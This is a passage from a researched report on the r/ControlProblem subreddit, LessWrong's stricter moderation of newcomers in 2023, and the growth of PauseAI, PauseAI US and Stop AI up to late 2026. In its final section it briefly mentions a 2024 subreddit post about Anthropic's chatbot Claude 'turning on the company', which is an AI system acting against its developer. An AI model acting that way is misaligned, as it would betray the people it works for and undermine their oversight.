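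The moderator's list of common failures overlaps with r/ControlProblem's rules. Some newcomers proposed to make AI safe by giving it a nice-sounding instruction, without explaining how to make it obey. Others, who arrived after the *Time* article, called the regulars doomsday cultists. The moderator thought this was an understandable reaction to a single article but had heard it too often. Other posts argued that alignment was doomed, and the moderator objected more to their poor reasoning than to their conclusion.

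First posts asking for help with depression would get extra scrutiny too. The moderator felt bad about this but said the site didn't have the resources to help everyone. They suggested writing a list of answers for people whom AI had made anxious or depressed.

In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), Ruby, another moderator, argued that the standard should depend on how many people arrive. Moderators will always make mistakes, and a stricter standard means they reject more good posts and accept fewer bad ones. A site can absorb some bad posts when few newcomers arrive, but if ten times as many came, Ruby would tolerate rejecting more good posts to protect the site.

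Ruby rated post quality on a scale from 0 (spam) to 7 (the work of the very best researchers). The moderators had been approving anything at level 2, meaning posts that were reasonably well written or at least earnest. They now wanted something between 2.5 and 4. Posts at level 4 did not ask questions that the standard introductions answer.

The same reasoning applies to r/ControlProblem, but its volunteers had fewer tools. LessWrong's moderators were also its programmers and could build what they needed. They planned and then built a public list of rejected posts, with reasons, so that readers could catch unfair decisions. In 2025, LessWrong's *Moderation Log* listed posts rejected for relying on AI-written text, among other reasons.

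They also limited how often some users could comment, for example to once a day, instead of banning them. Ruby worried that some of these limits amounted to 80% of a ban. In replies to *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong*, a post by a user under such a limit, the moderators called their methods an experiment. Their software could not yet limit posts and comments separately. If it could have, they would probably have limited only this user's posts.

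Users disagreed about the stricter rules. One commenter on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* thought that having to deal with a moderator at all could put off good newcomers. Another was sad for new users but said the change would have made the previous two weeks on the site much better. Someone trying to build an AI-powered test of whether people had absorbed the site's core essays doubted that it could measure this. Another user agreed that such a test would mostly reward people for giving the expected answers without understanding them. The same objection applies equally to an automatic questionnaire on Reddit.

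A newcomer whose first posts had gone badly sided with the moderators. Approval systems and hostile receptions both put people off, but this newcomer had found the downvotes and public criticism jarring and would have preferred a clear rejection with some friendly advice.

### Where beginners could ask

Ruby had considered rejecting all beginners' questions about AI but did not like turning beginners away. Instead, the moderators began blocking first posts that ignored the standard introductions and sending the people who posted them to threads for basic questions.

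Such threads were new enough that people had trouble finding them. In *Open and Welcome Thread, March 2023*, someone asked where to post possibly stupid questions about alignment and learned that a thread for them had opened the day before. It was part of a monthly series on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The series was still running in July, when *All AGI Safety questions welcome* (leillustrations and Stampy, 2023) again invited questions from people who had not searched for an answer first. The threads supplied material for Stampy, a project by Robert Miles's team to build an online list of questions and answers about AI safety.

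No record has turned up of the EA Forum tightening its rules that spring as LessWrong did. *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, an undated post by a member of the forum's team, favours lowering barriers for newcomers while keeping experienced users' interests in mind. *Postmortem on mod action on the April fools post* (2023) illustrates a drawback of openness. On 2 April, a new anonymous user published a post that broke several of the forum's rules. It stayed up for eleven and a half hours, more than nine of them after a moderator had noticed the first complaint.

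A thread for beginners is much easier to set up than an approval system. Moderators can pin one to the top of a subreddit without special software, and regulars who are tired of basic questions can ignore it. Whether r/ControlProblem had one in 2023 is unknown.

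## From the subreddit to PauseAI and other campaigns, 2023 to 2026

Some of the people who became alarmed about AI in spring 2023 went on to campaign. Joep Meindertsma, an entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May and put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold. He had first become worried about AI through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the source of the subreddit's name. The book is about the closest documented connection between PauseAI and r/ControlProblem. Both appealed to people who feared extinction, but there is no evidence that the campaign drew members from the subreddit.

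### What PauseAI wants

PauseAI calls for a pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, with no set end date. Training could resume only when developers could guarantee that a system was safe, and they could release a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The group also wants an international AI safety agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. On its EA Forum page, PauseAI applies the pause to systems more powerful than GPT-4, the same threshold as in the pause letter.

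The pause could therefore last far longer than the letter's six months, and it would never end if nobody learns to make such systems safe. In that respect PauseAI's proposal is closer to the indefinite halt that Yudkowsky demanded in *Time*. It differs from his mainly in emphasis, since Yudkowsky wrote about air strikes and PauseAI talks about a binding treaty, with verification and a standing body to enforce it.

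Meindertsma's precedents are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. Governments probably had less to lose from those agreements than they think they would lose by stopping AI. PauseAI more or less conceded this in a mid-2026 appeal for funds. It said countries had agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without much public pressure, but that the incentives to keep building AI are too strong for that to happen again.

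### Protests and recruitment

The first protest on PauseAI's own list was outside Google DeepMind in London on 19 May 2023, and the second was outside OpenAI in San Francisco the next day. Other accounts give PauseAI's first public action as a protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, attended by five people according to a press report. The list has 14 protests by 1 November, including six in London and two marked as not officially PauseAI's.

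The organisers planned protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October and announced them on the EA Forum in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. One participant reported a turnout of 30 to 40 and thought passers-by were fairly sympathetic, with perhaps one group in four taking a flyer. On 1 November PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park, where governments were holding the first AI Safety Summit. In its statement for the day, PauseAI (2023) asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if they felt unable to stop racing alone. The governments signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophe, and Meindertsma considered this a small first step.

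Meindertsma built the group on Discord, a chat service where communities can run their own servers. Members held weekly calls, and individual volunteers started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or contacting policymakers. PauseAI's *Take action* page directed newcomers to the Discord server first, and volunteers could still sign up there or through the website. Many of PauseAI's national chapters began as conversations on the server, according to its late 2025 newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

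Reddit seems to have mattered much less. In October 2024, PauseAI's online list of its social media channels included Discord, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn, YouTube and Instagram, but not Reddit. By March 2026, *Communities*, the AISafety.com directory of groups, listed Reddit among PauseAI's platforms. PauseAI may have its own subreddit by now, but no record shows when it opened or how many people use it.

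### Did r/ControlProblem feed the campaign?

No PauseAI recruitment post on r/ControlProblem has turned up, and no moderator of the subreddit is known to have organised for the group. The saved sidebar from late 2024 has no link to PauseAI, but several of its lists of links are blank in that copy, so one could easily have been lost.

The sidebar's rule about staying on topic also bans "political propaganda". Moderators could have removed a call to protest under that rule or allowed it because a pause was on topic, depending on how strictly they read the rule. How they applied it is unknown.

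Members who describe how they joined don't mention the subreddit either. A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia credits LessWrong posts and private discussions. Fournes, a former AI engineer who now runs PauseAI, became convinced of the danger in 2023 and spent about six months working out how to be most useful. Another LessWrong user had long expected misaligned AI to kill everyone but lacked the skills for technical research. When a pause became something governments might consider, this user quit a job in animal welfare to campaign for it.

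All these people wrote on LessWrong or the EA Forum, where one would expect to find members who came through those sites. Someone who saw a link on Reddit, joined the Discord server and handed out flyers in Melbourne would probably never have written about it on either site. The directory also recommends both PauseAI and r/ControlProblem and advises readers to join several groups, so some people very likely belong to both. No stronger connection is on record. Searching the subreddit's archived posts for PauseAI's name would at least show whether anyone advertised it there.

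### Does campaigning relieve anxiety?

One longtime PauseAI volunteer tells every new volunteer that "action is the antidote to anxiety", and gave the same advice in the LessWrong thread started by the person with nightmares about AI. The longtime volunteer also thinks ordinary mental-health advice still applies, and tells anyone in an acute crisis to recover first, since others will carry on the work in the meantime.

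The volunteer's story only partly fits the slogan. For about a year from March 2023 their anxiety grew, even though they were already donating money, helping with AI safety projects and volunteering for PauseAI online. One evening they broke down sobbing in the shower and decided to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant. They started a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, and began by handing out flyers. They had expected strangers to mock them, but almost everyone was nice. After one meeting with them, a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency.

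They now worry about presentations and talking to people instead of the end of the world. They also say they are anxious when they act and depressed when they don't, and they still think humanity will probably die soon. A year of online activism had not relieved the fear, but meeting people in person and seeing results, which a subreddit can't easily provide, seems to have helped.

Another person in the thread had overcome an earlier bout of fear by ignoring AI risk. When they returned to the subject to do something about it, the anxiety came back more vividly. Talking to friends at home and meeting calm, effective people at PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference, made it bearable. Company may provide much of the relief credited to action in the slogan. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a report on the British group's activities, says the group's social events strengthened the sense of community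 that keeps members active for months and years.

In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the LessWrong copy of PauseAI's appeal for funds, another founder of the Australian group recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. The meeting that followed, with a politician's staffer, left this volunteer "confused and demoralised". The group now shares sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer to meetings.

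PauseAI's leadership has sometimes asked for much more than a few emails. In September 2026, during a surge of public interest in AI safety, Fournes urged people in the field to drop everything for a few days, work overtime and contact journalists and politicians. In the post, Fournes described the mood as hopeful, stressed, terrified and ecstatic. Fournes has also argued that the best chance of reducing the risk of extinction is to get more people to freak out about AI as fast as possible. That may be sound political strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that joining will make people less afraid, or with Anna Salamon's warning against working to exhaustion.

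No known study has measured volunteers' anxiety before and after they joined. Most people who recommend activism stuck with it, and those who burned out and left are less likely to be around to advise newcomers.

### PauseAI US and Stop AI

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and directs, is a separate organisation from PauseAI. *Upcoming Protest for AI Safety*, a notice for protests in several American cities, described the two as legally distinct, but outsiders often confused them. In early 2026 PauseAI still listed Elmore among its national chapter leaders.

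The relationship broke down over how to treat people who work for AI companies. Elmore criticises them publicly and by name, and has written that it is wrong to work for the companies or defend them. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI told its members by email that it no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership. It wrote that it condemns harmful actions but does not attack anyone's character, and that such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence.

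LessWrong users argued about this at length in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Even some critics of Elmore thought PauseAI's principle was absurd, since people's actions are among the best evidence of their character. One commenter summarised her case as saying that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that public callouts bring in donations and recruits. But callouts also drive recruits away. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed PauseAI approved of her approach. Both effects could be real, and nobody in the thread had figures for either.

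Stop AI, an American group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on developing artificial general intelligence. Ben and Severin, two activists who surveyed campaigns that people could join in 2025, called it "the spicy end" of the range because it uses civil disobedience, and thought PauseAI was best equipped to take in new members. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. Before a sit-in planned for October 2024, an organiser stressed that the group was nonviolent and refused to work with activists who had other plans.

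One of Stop AI's leaders said that a co-founder punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place. The co-founder was still missing in July 2026.

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both movements faced questions afterwards. PauseAI already considered being associated with violence one of the worst things that could happen to it, and it promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Nothing connects r/ControlProblem with either episode.

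### The campaigns and the forum by December 2026

By mid-2026 PauseAI had a small paid staff, more than 15 national groups and about 200 people a month applying to volunteer. Its French group had over a hundred paying members. PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, whereas the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026, though a later donation was expected to keep it going for about two more months. There is no record of whether it has since raised enough to continue into 2027.

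Its protests have grown much larger since Brussels. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, names PauseAI as the group behind that rally and reports that hundreds joined a separate London march on 5 December, which the environmental group Extinction Rebellion organised with Pull The Plug. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered an October protest outside OpenAI's headquarters that was part of a nationwide day of action in the United States.

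As the movement grows, fewer of its members may share the subreddit's main concern. The maths teacher estimates that about half of the people who join PauseAI Australia care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. PauseAI's latest campaign starts with the fear of losing one's job and works up to extinction. This creates a risk, which a LessWrong commenter relayed from a group chat, that more skilled political operators could take over a large movement whose members only loosely agree. AI companies might, for instance, get an exemption for their own "safety research" written into a treaty and carry on as before. Fournes replied that a movement built around one precise demand is harder to capture. That seems right, but only if members would notice when somebody watered the demand down.

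Much less is known about r/ControlProblem's recent condition. In March 2026 the directory *Communities* rated the subreddit "very active", but it gives dozens of other groups, including university clubs, the same rating and doesn't explain its criteria.

No posts from 2025 or 2026 have turned up, so the most recent evidence is a saved front page from late 2024 with thirteen posts. Few of them concern research, mainly a request for a summary of progress on alignment and Robert Miles's video. Two others are closer to news. One lists when prominent people in AI expect general intelligence, and the other is about Anthropic's chatbot Claude turning on the company. Beginners' questions still appeared despite the rules, including one asking why an AI told to make paperclips wouldn't simply understand that nobody wanted the whole universe turned into them.

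Several users wrote about politics and public opinion. One compared racing to build general intelligence before China does to Indians helping the British colonise India. The film-maker complained that hardly anyone outside "this bubble" cared about AI safety, and hoped to do for AI what *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, had done for nuclear war. That is an attempt to change people's minds rather than organised campaigning. As far as the copy shows, nobody in the thirteen posts mentioned PauseAI, announced a protest or asked readers to contact a politician.
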